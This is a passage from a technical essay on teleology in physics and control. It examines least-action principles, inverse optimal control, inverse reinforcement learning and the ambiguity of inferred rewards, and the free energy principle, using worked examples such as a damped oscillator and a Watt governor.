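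Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, prove a similar general result. For a particle in one dimension, the action is least on every short enough path and typically a saddle point on longer ones. They compare this to a sphere, where an arc of a great circle is the shortest route only until it reaches the point opposite its start. With the potential x⁴, the action stops being least at about 65 per cent of half a swing, and with |x| at 133 per cent. For a body moving vertically in the uniform gravity near the ground, the action is least however long it moves.

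The action is never a true maximum, because adding a small, fast wiggle to the path raises the kinetic energy much more than it changes the potential energy. Similarly, the light in the concave mirror takes the longest path only among those made of two straight lines that meet on the mirror, since any detour along the way would lengthen it.

Gray and Taylor point out that a path is a real motion if and only if every short enough piece of it has least action. This condition is equivalent to Newton's law, which also applies moment by moment, so it is no evidence that the particle economizes over its whole path. Even the word "least" is partly a convention. Gray (2009), in *Principle of least action*, notes that reversing the sign of the action leaves the equations of motion unchanged but turns the principle into one of greatest action.

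### The fixed endpoint

The endpoint seems to offer a better argument that nature has purposes. Hamilton's principle fixes the final position in advance, and changing that position changes the whole path, so the particle seems to move as it does now for the sake of where it will be later. Feynman expressed the puzzle by asking whether light can "smell the nearby paths" and check them against each other.

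The derivation of Newton's law shows that no such foresight is needed. It uses the endpoint only to set η to zero there, and the resulting equation gives the acceleration at each moment from the force at that moment. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, makes the related point that both endpoints are premises of the explanation. When we ask why light took this path from A to B, we already take B as given, and B need not be special.

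For the frictionless ball, the choice of endpoint can even leave the motion undetermined. If the ball starts at the bottom, it returns there after a time π, whatever its initial speed. All these motions have zero action, so fixing both endpoints at the bottom doesn't determine which one occurs. If we instead require the ball to be at x = 1 at time π, no motion fits. As Gray explains, physicists usually have a starting position and velocity in mind, which determine a single motion, and they pick the endpoint to match.

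### Explaining a motion by its whole path

Leibniz answered the objection that light can't plan its route by saying that the path follows from a law of nature, which requires no more thought in the light than a law of collision requires in the colliding bodies. He also accepted that a complete mechanical explanation exists alongside the one by final causes.

McDonough thinks philosophers have dismissed this position too quickly. Many of them accept purposive explanations of a heat-seeking missile, which has no thoughts and doesn't act for its own good. They look for behaviour that would adjust to changed circumstances to bring about the same result. Light seems to qualify, since light travelling from A to C still takes the most determined path if we move the mirror.

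But the light that now reaches C is a different ray, which left A in a different direction. If we deflect the original ray with a prism, it ends up somewhere else, and its new path is the most determined one to that new place. A missile knocked off course turns back towards the same target, but the ray has no such target unless we count "taking a stationary path" as one, and it would do that however we deflected it.

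Glick defends a more modest claim, that the principle of least action can explain things without describing a cause or a familiar kind of goal. He treats the principle as a constraint on a system's whole history, comparable to the conservation of energy. The philosopher Marc Lange had argued that conservation laws explain in this way because they would still hold if the particular forces were different. Glick argues that the action principle is similarly resilient, since it survived the change from Newton's mechanics to relativity. Max Planck thought this gave it "the highest position among physical laws".

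In a 1968 book that Glick quotes, Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam take the opposite view, that the choice between the differential equation and the action is purely a matter of convenience. Equivalence alone does not prove this, because equivalent statements might still differ in what they explain. On Glick's account, though, anything like a goal would be a feature of the whole motion and not a later state, so the action principle would not make the bottom of the bowl the ball's goal.

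Quantum mechanics gives another explanation of why the action is stationary. In Feynman's formulation, each path from A to B contributes a complex number, exp(iS/ħ), where S is the path's action and ħ is a very small constant. If S differs greatly between neighbouring paths, their contributions point in different directions and cancel. Near a path where S is stationary, they point in almost the same direction and add up. Everyday objects have actions so much larger than ħ that only the paths close to a stationary one matter.

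Yemima Ben-Menahem concluded in 2018 that this finally defeats the teleological reading. Glick objects that the paths lie in an abstract space of configurations, so their "interference" is not a physical mechanism like that of water waves. He adds that the agreement between the two theories doesn't establish which one explains the other. These objections leave open what the quantum formula means, but they don't imply that the particle has a goal, and Glick sees no reason to regard the formula as teleological.

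Another defender, Terekhovich (2015), asks in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* in what sense the possible paths, including the unrealized ones, are real, and draws on Leibniz's idea that possible things strive for existence. *A Justification of Legitimate Teleological Explanations in Physics Education* uses necessary constraints to argue that some explanations citing an end state are legitimate in teaching, but not those implying that inanimate objects act intentionally.

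### Which equations come from an action

Gray notes that the usual principle does not cover most systems with friction. The inverse problem of the calculus of variations is to determine which equations of motion make some action stationary.

Helmholtz found conditions in 1887 that resemble the symmetry test for gradient systems. An action is a function of a whole path, and its gradient is one side of the equation of motion, so the same kind of test applies, with integrals over time in place of sums. Consider the damped oscillator, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k with friction c:

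m d²x/dt² + c dx/dt + kx = 0.

For any two changes of path η and ζ that vanish at the ends, swapping η and ζ must leave the integral of ζ times each term, applied to η, unchanged. The spring term passes, and so does the second derivative, after two integrations by parts. The friction term fails, because

∫ζ(dη/dt) dt = −∫η(dζ/dt) dt.

Friction spoils the symmetry here just as rotation did for the damped spiral. No Lagrangian gives the equation in exactly this form, but multiplying the equation by e^(ct/m) leaves its solutions unchanged and lets it pass:

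d/dt(m e^(ct/m) dx/dt) + k e^(ct/m) x = 0.

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation of

L = e^(ct/m)(½mv² − ½kx²).

For a single equation that gives the acceleration in terms of position, velocity and time, a suitable multiplier always exists, at least over a limited range of states. With two equations there may be none. The American mathematician Jesse Douglas worked out the possibilities in 1941. Suppose two equal masses each have a spring of their own, a third spring joins them, and friction acts only on the first:

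d²x/dt² = −2x + y − 2 dx/dt,  d²y/dt² = x − 2y.

The multiplier is now a symmetric matrix with three unknown entries, and Douglas's conditions give three independent linear equations for them. The only solution is zero, so no Lagrangian in the two positions, their velocities and time determines this motion. The masses still come to rest, so the system has a strict Lyapunov function by the converse theorem. If the friction is equal on both masses, the factor e^(2t) gives a Lagrangian as before.

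### The damped oscillator's action and its energy

The damped oscillator has both an action and a quantity that falls over time, its mechanical energy, which friction turns into heat. The factor e^(ct/m) is in the Lagrangian because it makes the equation pass the symmetry test and, unlike the energy, it does not measure any physical quantity in the oscillator.

If the oscillator overshoots as it settles, its action is again least only on paths shorter than half an oscillation, and is a saddle point on longer ones. If friction is strong enough to prevent oscillation, the action is least on paths of any length. For the ball in the bowl, the change between these cases comes at b = 2, the same value that determines whether a metric can extend to the resting state. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) finds the same change from minimum to saddle point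 in other non-conservative systems, using Lagrangians that depend on the action itself.

The Lagrangian also leads to a Lyapunov function. Replace x with X = e^(ct/2m)x, which cancels the decay. X obeys the equation of an oscillator without friction, so its energy is constant. Written in terms of x and v, that constant is e^(ct/m)G, where

G = ½mv² + ½cxv + ½kx².

So G shrinks exactly as e^(−ct/m). If the oscillator is underdamped, G is also positive at every state except rest, so unlike the energy, it is a strict Lyapunov function.

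The damped spiral is a case of this. Eliminating y from its two equations leaves

d²x/dt² + 2 dx/dt + 5x = 0,

a damped oscillator with m = 1, c = 2 and k = 5. Substituting v = −x − 2y into G gives 2(x² + y²), four times the V that we first used for the spiral. We can therefore truthfully say that the spiral lowers its squared distance from the origin, or that it makes an exponentially weighted action stationary.

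### Adding variables

In 1931 the English mathematician Harry Bateman found another way to give the damped oscillator an action. He added a second variable y and used the Lagrangian

L = m(dx/dt)(dy/dt) + (c/2)(x dy/dt − y dx/dt) − kxy.

Requiring the action to be stationary when y varies gives the damped equation for x. Requiring the same when x varies gives an equation for y with the sign of the friction reversed, so y gains energy while x loses it.

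This trick works for any differential equation. For dx/dt = f(x), take L = p(dx/dt − f(x)), with one new variable p for each old one. Varying p gives back the original equation. For the damped spiral, the two new variables spiral outwards at the same rate as x and y spiral inwards. Stable, unstable and chaotic systems all have an action of this kind, so we can't use its existence to tell them apart. The solutions don't minimize the action either, because L is proportional to p, so changing the sign of a variation in p changes the sign of its effect on the action.

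### An acceleration cost for gravity

A recent proposal drops the fixed endpoint. Moreno-Bote (2026), in *The Reward Function and the Least Cost Principle for Gravitation*, treats the motion of particles as the solution of a control problem, with only the starting positions and velocities given. For one particle on a line with acceleration a, the quantity to minimize is

C = ∫₀^∞ e^(−γt)[½ma² − R(x, v)] dt.

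The first term penalizes acceleration, R is a reward that depends on the state, and γ, which is positive, makes later times count for less. Moreno-Bote derives the squared acceleration from symmetry requirements. He then infers R from the known force, a method that engineers also use to find costs for feedback controllers. For a force F(x), one suitable reward is

R = −v² dF/dx − F²/(2m) + γvF.

For gravity, the corresponding reward is higher when particles move fast relative to each other and lower when they move directly towards or away from each other. He concludes that gravity favours relative motion and nearly circular orbits, which he suggests might be features of an "interesting" universe.

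His appendix contains an identity that makes this conclusion doubtful. Substitute R into C and integrate by parts, assuming that vF stays bounded. If the particle starts at x₀ with velocity v₀, the result is

C = −v₀F(x₀) + ∫₀^∞ e^(−γt)(ma − F)²/(2m) dt.

The first term depends only on the starting state, so the motion can't change it. The second is the squared violation of Newton's law, added up over time. Its minimum is zero, reached when ma = F. The actual motion minimizes the cost because the reward was built from the force that produces that motion. The same construction works for other smooth forces that keep vF bounded. The Freidlin–Wentzell action has a similar form, but it also measures how probable each departure is.

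The reward is not unique either. Moreno-Bote notes that adding v dB/dx − γB to R, for any function B(x), changes C only by an amount fixed at the start. He therefore bases his interpretation on the terms quadratic in velocity, which B cannot alter. But those terms have the opposite sign when the force repels rather than attracts, as it does between two electric charges of the same sign. Relative motion then lowers the reward, and motion along the line between the charges raises it.

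Moreno-Bote also simulated particles under forces that fall off with distance as 1/r^(2+ε), and found that the cost was lowest at ε = 0, which is Newton's law. He had computed the reward from Newton's law, so the identity guarantees this result. If he had computed the reward from the law with ε = 0.05, the minimum would have been at ε = 0.05.

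## Costs and rewards inferred from stable behaviour

Moreno-Bote worked backwards from the motion of particles to a cost that the motion minimizes. Engineers have done similar calculations for controllers since the 1960s, and machine learning researchers now infer rewards from behaviour. Usually many costs or rewards fit the same behaviour.

### Optimal control

An aircraft and its autopilot form a closed loop. The aircraft is the plant, the system being controlled. The autopilot is the controller, a rule u = k(x) that gives the control u, such as a flap angle, for each state x. To compare controllers, an engineer chooses a running cost ℓ(x, u), which accumulates over time. The optimal controller has the lowest total cost from every starting state x, and that lowest total is the cost-to-go J(x).

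Tedrake takes as his plant a brick of unit mass on a frictionless surface, which a force u pushes along a line:

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = u.

If the cost is the time until the brick rests at the origin, and the force is never larger than 1, the best controller starting from rest pushes as hard as it can towards the origin and then brakes as hard as it can. If the running cost is x² + v² + u², the best controller is u = −x − √3v, and the cost-to-go is

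J = √3x² + 2xv + √3v².

One can check this without calculating a single trajectory. Suppose the controller uses some arbitrary control for an instant and the optimal one from then on. The total cost cannot be less than J, and it equals J if the control in that instant was optimal too. So

0 = minᵤ [ℓ(x, u) + dJ/dt],

where dJ/dt depends on u because the control affects the motion. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. For the brick, the bracket works out as (u + x + √3v)², which is never negative and is zero exactly when u = −x − √3v.

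Under the optimal controller, the cost-to-go J falls at a rate equal to the running cost ℓ. If ℓ is positive everywhere except at rest, J is a strict Lyapunov function for the closed loop. J is Massera's integral with the running cost as the weight. Tedrake points out that a Lyapunov function is much easier to find than a cost-to-go, because it may fall at any rate.

With this controller the brick obeys dx/dt = v, dv/dt = −x − √3v. These are the equations of the ball in the bowl with friction b = √3. The ball therefore moves exactly as an optimally controlled brick would, although it has no controller and nobody chose a cost for it.

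### Where the plant ends and the controller begins

Now take a system with one variable, dx/dt = −3x, and try to infer a cost from its motion. For a plant dx/dt = ax + u with the controller u = −kx, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives a running cost qx² + u² with

q = k² − 2ak,

and the cost-to-go is kx².

Different systems can produce the same trajectory, x₀e^(−3t). If the plant does nothing by itself, so that dx/dt = u, the controller is u = −3x, and it minimizes the integral of 9x² + u². If the plant already decays, with dx/dt = −2x + u, the controller only adds u = −x, and it minimizes the integral of 5x² + u². If the plant alone follows dx/dt = −3x, there is no controller and no cost.

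More generally, any split with a between −3 and 3 gives the weight q = 9 − a². The cost depends on where the observer draws the boundary between plant and controller, which the equation dx/dt = −3x does not specify. In a room heated under thermostat control, the observer can find this boundary by inspecting the equipment, but not from the temperature curve alone.

The ball in the bowl shows that moving the boundary between plant and controller can change which quantities the cost penalizes. If the plant is a brick and the controller supplies both the bowl's pull and the friction, then with b = √3 the cost is x² + v² + u², which penalizes distance from the bottom. If the pull belongs to the plant, the controller supplies only the friction, u = −bv. It then minimizes the integral of b²v² + u², which does not include position, even though the ball still ends up at the bottom. The cost-to-go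 is b(x² + v²), or 2b times the ball's energy.

### When no standard cost fits

With the boundary fixed, the claim that a controller is optimal can be false. Take the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −1.5x. The closed loop is dx/dt = −0.5x, so it settles. But the formula gives q = 2.25 − 3 = −0.75, and a negative weight on x² would reward being away from rest. This controller is not optimal for any cost of the standard form, which requires a nonnegative weight on the state and a positive weight on the control.

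For this plant, k must be at least 2, which means the closed loop returns to rest at least as fast as the plant alone would diverge from it. Controllers with k between 1 and 2 stabilize the plant but are too weak to be optimal. At k = 2 the weight on the state is zero and the cost is u² alone. Applying no control would then have zero cost, so u = −2x is optimal only among controllers that bring the state to rest.

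In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which stabilizing linear controllers are optimal for some cost of this kind. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) credits him with inventing inverse optimal control, but Bellman and Kalaba had already worked back from optimal policies to their criteria in some simple cases in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963). Kalman found that, when there is a single control, the feedback of an optimal controller must not amplify a disturbance to that control at any frequency, including zero. The controller u = −1.5x fails at frequency zero. If a constant push d is added to the control, the state settles at 2d and the controller contributes −3d. The total control is then −2d, twice the size of the disturbance.

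For the brick, the control u = −x − bv is optimal exactly when b is at least √2, because the required weight on v² is b² − 2, which cannot be negative. So a ball with friction b = 1 is not an optimally controlled brick, and someone who knew that the plant was a frictionless brick could discover this by watching it move. If the bowl's pull is instead treated as part of the plant, the friction is optimal for every positive b.

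Optimality loses this content if other forms of cost are allowed. The running cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero when u = −1.5x and positive otherwise, so that controller is optimal. Every linear controller u = −kx is optimal in the same way for the cost (u + kx)², even if it drives the state to infinity. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) gives a discrete-time example in which a controller makes the state grow by 10 per cent at each step while a cost of this type stays at zero.

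They therefore require more. The running cost must be positive whenever the state or the control is nonzero, though it may contain products of the two. They prove that every stabilizing linear controller minimizes the total of some such cost. For the plant dx/dt = x + u and the controller u = −1.5x, one can take

ℓ = (u + x)² + x²/4.

The cost-to-go is x²/2, and the bracket in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is (u + 1.5x)².

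This cost penalizes departures from u = −x rather than control itself. If we write w for u + x, the plant becomes dx/dt = w, the controller becomes w = −x/2, and the cost becomes x²/4 + w², which has the standard form. The product term has the same effect as moving the boundary between plant and controller, since part of the old controller now counts as plant. An observer who allows such terms gives up the fixed boundary that made the claim testable.

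Zanon and Bemporad also show that infinitely many costs fit each stabilizing controller. More than one cost can fit the same controller even when products of state and control are excluded. For example, xv is the rate of change of x²/2, so adding it to the brick's running cost changes the total by −x₀²/2 for every control that brings the brick to rest at x = 0. That amount depends only on the starting position, so x² + v² + u² and x² + xv + v² + u² have the same optimal controller.

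Zanon and Bemporad use this freedom. They start with a linear controller that already works well and want a second controller that copies it but also stays within limits, such as a maximum force. The second controller repeatedly plans ahead by minimizing a cost, so they need a cost whose minimizer is the original controller. Among the costs that fit, they can choose one that keeps the computation accurate. The choice also affects behaviour when a limit forces the second controller to depart from the first, because costs that produce the same controller without limits can produce different departures from it.

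### Control-Lyapunov functions

Engineers often work backwards with nonlinear plants because the forward problem, finding the optimal controller for a given cost, is too hard. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* describes it as essentially impossible for nonlinear systems with more than a few states. An easier starting point is a control-Lyapunov function. This function V is lowest at the resting state, and at every other state some choice of control makes it fall. Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, which describes a motion that is already fixed, it is used for a plant that still needs a controller.

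Suppose the plant is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, with a single control. Then

dV/dt = F + Gu,

where F is the rate at which V would change without control and G measures how strongly the control affects V. Where G is zero the control has no influence on V, so F must already be negative there. In 1989 Eduardo Sontag published a formula that turns any such V into a stabilizing controller:

u = −(F + √(F² + G⁴))/G,

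with u = 0 where G is zero. Substituting this gives dV/dt = −√(F² + G⁴), which is negative away from rest.

The controller also turns out to be optimal. It minimizes the integral of q(x) + r(x)u², with

q = (√(F² + G⁴) − F)/2,  r = G²/[2(F + √(F² + G⁴))],

and the cost-to-go is V itself. For the plant dx/dt = x + u and V = x²/2, we get F = x² and G = x. Sontag's controller is then u = −(1 + √2)x, and q + ru² is a constant multiple of x² + u². Nobody supplied that cost. It came out of the choice of V.

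In *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers*, Krstić and Bhan (2026) let the engineer choose in advance how the cost of control grows with its size. Their formula then gives a controller, a positive cost on the state and a weight on the control, again with V as the cost-to-go. If the cost of control grows as its square, the optimal controller is twice another controller that stabilizes the plant. This agrees with the linear example, where k had to be at least 2. The controller u = −1.5x is not optimal for any such cost because half of it, −0.75x, is too weak to stabilize dx/dt = x + u.

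Engineers call a cost of this kind "meaningful". In *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025), the word means only that the cost is zero when the states and the suitably weighted controls are all zero, and positive otherwise. The paper's example is a vehicle that can roll and turn but not slide sideways. The cost includes the square of its forward speed divided by its distance from the target, so any forward speed at the target makes the cost infinite. The paper presents this as a benefit because it discourages the vehicle from leaving. However, this term comes from the formula for the controller, not from a measurement of how much it matters if the vehicle moves.

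With products of state and control allowed, the construction works for any stabilizing controller k(x) and any V that strictly falls in its closed loop. Let the running cost be

ℓ = −(F + Gu) + r(x)(u − k(x))².

At u = k(x) this is the rate at which V falls, which is positive away from rest, and it stays positive for every other u if r(x) is large enough. For any control that brings the system to rest, the total cost is

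V(x₀) + ∫ r(x)(u − k(x))² dt.

As in Moreno-Bote's identity for gravity, the starting state fixes the first term, and the second term is zero only if the control always follows k. The converse theorem guarantees a Lyapunov function V for every asymptotically stable closed loop, so a positive cost always exists. Finding such a cost therefore shows only that the system settles, unless one restricts the cost in advance.

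### Inferring rewards

Reinforcement learning addresses the same problem as optimal control, but usually maximizes rewards instead of minimizing costs. At each step an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a state s′ with a certain probability, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ < 1. A policy, like a controller, is a rule for choosing actions.

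In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a reward from observed behaviour, partly to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing. They described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and found far too many to identify the agent's own. A reward of zero everywhere is always among them, since it makes every policy optimal. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward and gives a usable answer, but the agent's own reward might make its policy only slightly better than the alternatives.

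Rewards that look specific can be just as misleading. Suppose a robot walks along a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C, with a charger beyond C where the walk ends. At each step it can go forwards or backwards, and it always goes forwards. With γ = 0.9, this is optimal if the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and nothing for anything else. It is also optimal if the robot gets no reward for reaching the charger but loses 0.19 for stepping back from C to B, 0.171 for stepping back from B to A, and 0.081 for walking into the end wall at A. The robot's walk therefore doesn't show whether it is seeking the charger or avoiding retreat.

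The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero where the walk ends. Here Φ is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the three rooms. Over a whole path, each added Φ cancels against the next one, and only −Φ at the starting state remains. No choice of action can change that amount. Adding xv to the brick's running cost left its controller unchanged for the same reason.

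### What more data can and cannot separate

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards remain possible after an observer has seen unlimited data of a given kind. Their results for four kinds of data are roughly as follows.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
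| Which actions are optimal in every state | Potential shaping, how much worse each rejected action is, and how the reward for an action divides among its possible outcomes |
| A noisy policy, in which costlier mistakes are rarer | Potential shaping and the division among outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of behaviour of any length | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Noiseless comparisons of the same pieces | Rewards for impossible moves and the overall scale, and in some environments much more |

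If a judge always prefers the better of two pieces of behaviour, we learn only their order. Noise helps because, if the judge errs more often when the two are nearly equal, we can also infer from the error rate how far apart they are. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that human behaviour seldom fits such formulas perfectly.

Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless for computing a good policy in the same environment, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 0 for both outcomes have the same average as rewards of 100 and −100, so both fit the same behaviour. If the action always leads to the first state in a new environment, its reward is 0 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the two environments'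 transition probabilities differ, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward in the new one. The result relies on rewards that depend on the outcome s′. This ambiguity does not arise if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

### Assumptions that restore identification

Much recent work assumes that the agent is noisy in a particular way. It receives a bonus for randomness, so the probability of each action is

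π(a|s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]),

where Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of the state, and β says how strongly value governs choice. If the reward depends only on s and a, rearranging gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where E is the average over next states. An observer who knows the policy, β, γ and the transition probabilities still doesn't know V. Any V at all gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The missing hundred are the values of V.

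*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) described this ambiguity, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended the result to continuous states and actions. There too, behaviour in a fixed environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to its values in situations that never arise.

One way to get a unique answer is to fix part of the reward in advance. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents one such convention from econometrics and another from machine learning. Econometricians commonly set the reward for a reference action, such as doing nothing, to zero in every state. The equation for that action then has V as its only unknown, and it has a single solution because γ is less than 1. All the other rewards can then be calculated from V. But if doing nothing is actually pleasant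 in some states and painful in others, the error affects every reward in the answer.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses least squares to select one reward from those that fit. Such rules make the estimate well defined but don't guarantee that it is correct, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) acknowledges. For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, some reward makes the noisy model fit, so a good fit is no evidence that the agent chooses actions as the model describes. If it doesn't, the selected reward may not be the agent's own.

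Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. In the example with 100 states, two environments give 800 equations for 600 unknowns (400 rewards, plus 100 values of V for each environment). The method requires that the reward stay the same and that the agent adapt its policy to each environment. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a 2022 theorem that several environments with linearly independent transition probabilities guarantee that a learned reward will transfer, even if the observer cannot fully determine it.

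The readings of dx/dt = −3x can be told apart in the same way. Suppose x is added to the right-hand side and the controller, if there is one, re-optimizes for the new plant. The state then decays at the rate √10 (about 3.16) if the cost is 9x² + u², √6 (about 2.45) if it is 5x² + u², and 2 if there is no controller. But a controller that keeps its old rule also gives 2, so the test works only if the controller re-optimizes.

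Rewards are harder to infer when other agents are involved. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which a follower responds to another player's policy. From a single fixed pair of policies, it can be impossible to recover the follower's reward exactly, or even to find a substitute that would lead to nearly the same best responses. Missing variables can also distort the inferred reward. If a model omits a bridge closure, a driver who avoids the bridge may seem to dislike bridges. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that learned rewards can include the effects of constraints and beliefs in this way. It adds that two methods can produce the same policy but attribute different parts of it to reward and noise.

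### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They represent an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to split it into p and R.

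Every reward is then possible, because for any R there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. The robot in the corridor could be a competent planner with a reward for reaching the charger, or a planner that always chooses the worst available option, with a penalty for reaching the charger. Watching it in more corridors would not show which, because both planner-reward pairs produce the same behaviour in all of them. Whatever an assistant did to serve the robot's reward, for some compatible reward it would fall short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

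One might hope to rule out the strange pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They compare the reasonable pair with three degenerate ones:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does
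- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does

Each degenerate pair of planner and reward takes only a few more lines of code than the policy. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest available. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds only a few lines, so simplicity can barely distinguish an agent's reward from its negative.

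The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest possible description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, a term with no settled definition. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about the planner or the reward, which the observer cannot get from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

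The shortest program for the robot's policy might, however, store a reward for the charger and search for a route to it. Even then, the degenerate pair with a reward of zero can use that program as its planner. In this pair, the stored reward and the search are part of a planner that ignores its input. An observer who sees only the policy has no reason to label them differently, but one who could read the program would find the stored reward and the search.

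## The free energy principle and reading physical systems as making inferences

Inferring a cost or a reward attributes something like desires to a system, and the free energy principle adds something like beliefs. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the principle in 2006 as a theory of the brain, and by 2013 he had extended it to anything that persists while keeping a boundary between itself and its surroundings. According to the principle, one can describe such a thing as minimizing a single quantity, variational free energy, and its internal states as inferring what lies outside.

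### From a steady state to an inference

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, lay out the argument as a list of conditions and assumptions. Three rooms in a row are enough to follow it. Let b be the temperature of the middle room and x and y the temperatures of the outer rooms, all relative to the air outdoors. Each room loses heat to the outdoors and exchanges heat with its neighbours:

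dy/dt = b − 2y,  db/dt = x + y − 3b,  dx/dt = b − 2x.

Each temperature also receives small random kicks of equal strength, like those we gave the damped spiral.

The argument starts from a steady state. Like the noisy spiral, the rooms have a long-run density p proportional to exp(−V/ε), which the principle calls the steady-state density. The surprise of a state is −log p, here V/ε plus a constant, so rare states have high surprise. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) applies the earlier split of the noiseless motion to this quantity, so that the descending part lowers surprise. The rooms have no circulating part, and their V is

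V = ½[x² + y² + b² + (x − b)² + (y − b)²].

The argument also needs a Markov blanket, a set of states given which the internal and external states are statistically independent. Let x be the internal temperature, y the external temperature and b the blanket temperature. At a given b, x and y are independent because no term of V multiplies x by y. Each then has a normal distribution with mean b/2 and variance ε/2.

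Now read x as a belief about y, namely a normal distribution centred on x with variance ε/2. The variational free energy is

F = −log p(b) + D,

where D is the relative entropy between this belief and the actual distribution of y at the given b. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise of the blanket state. Here D = (x − b/2)²/ε, and therefore

dx/dt = −2(x − b/2) = −ε ∂F/∂x.

Apart from the kicks, the internal room follows steepest descent on free energy, and its "belief" moves towards the correct one. We can truthfully say it infers the temperature of a room it doesn't touch, although the only process involved is heat flowing through a wall.

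The full principle divides the blanket into sensory states, which internal states do not affect directly, and active states, which external states do not affect directly. It also requires a smooth map from the most likely internal state to the most likely external state for each blanket state. In active inference, the active states also lower free energy, so the system changes its surroundings to fit its predictions as well as changing its predictions to fit its surroundings.

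### A Watt governor that makes predictions

The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines keeps their speed nearly constant. The engine turns a spindle with two balls hanging from it on arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor a standard example of regulation without internal representations. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) described the governor as performing active inference.

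Let ω be the engine's speed, ψ the angle of the arms and ψ₀ the angle at equilibrium. Near equilibrium the speed obeys

dω/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀),

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque.

Baltieri and colleagues attribute to the governor a model in which the angle it observes is a hidden state plus noise. The hidden state returns to ψ₀ at a rate α, also with noise. If μ is the governor's estimate of the hidden state and μ′ the estimate of its rate of change, the free energy is, up to a constant,

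F = ½[π(ψ − μ)² + ρ(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²].

The precisions π and ρ are the inverse variances of the two noises. Perception lowers F by changing μ, and action lowers F by changing a variable a, which alters the angle.

They then take α to be very large, so that μ goes almost at once to ψ₀ and stays there, whatever the arms are doing. Only the equation for action is left:

da/dt = −π (∂ψ/∂a)(ψ − ψ₀).

Setting π = k/I and ∂ψ/∂a = sin ψ₀ turns this into the engine's equation, with a in place of ω.

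The match is weak evidence of inference, because π and ∂ψ/∂a could be chosen to produce it. Any feedback of the form −c(ψ − ψ₀), with c positive, also fits. The governor's "prediction" is just a set point, since nothing the governor observes changes it.

The description omits the condition for the governor to be stable. The linearized engine and governor settle only if b/m is greater than 2G/(Iω₀), where b is now the friction on the arms, m the mass of a ball, G the load on the engine and ω₀ its equilibrium speed. With less friction, the speed swings more and more widely. Neither b nor m appears in the matched equation, so it describes unstable governors as well as it describes stable ones. F is also not a Lyapunov function here. With μ fixed at ψ₀, F equals ½π(ψ − ψ₀)² plus a constant, so it rises every time the arms overshoot.

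Baltieri and colleagues don't claim that the governor contains a model. In their view, the noise terms express an observer's uncertainty, and looking for them inside the machine is a category mistake. They also say one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They value the description as a common mathematical language for control and inference. For example, a large α gives regulation, while a small α gives passive estimation of whatever is causing the observations.

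### How often the conditions hold

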